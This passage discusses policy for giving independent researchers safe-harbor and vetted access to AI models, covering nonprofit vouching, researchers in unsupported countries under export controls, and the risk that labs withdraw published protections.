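A researcher without a university would have worse chances. She could still appeal a suspension, and Longpre and colleagues wanted nonprofits such as EleutherAI, which grew out of an online community of volunteers, to be able to vouch for researchers too. Vouching by nonprofits is a reasonable solution for independent researchers who already know someone in the field. A newcomer with a good idea but no contacts would have to rely on the appeal, and would probably not get access to a model that has no safeguards.

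Safe harbors and vetted access wouldn't help a researcher in a country that Anthropic doesn't support. A safe harbor protects people who follow the rules, and she would be breaking one by using Claude at all. A foreign university could vouch for researchers in supported countries, but an AI company's promise can't override export controls like the US government's order of June 2026. Researchers in unsupported countries can study open-weight models, or ask colleagues in supported countries to design and run their own tests of closed models.

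The researcher's protection would also depend entirely on the lab continuing to offer it. A published promise would still help her, because a lab that had publicly authorised her research would find it harder to persuade a court that she had no permission, and breaking the promise would damage the lab's reputation. But the lab could withdraw the promise for future studies at any time, perhaps just after an embarrassing result. The EU Code is a little harder to abandon, because a company that stopped following it would still have to satisfy the AI Act in some other way, though not necessarily by giving outsiders access.
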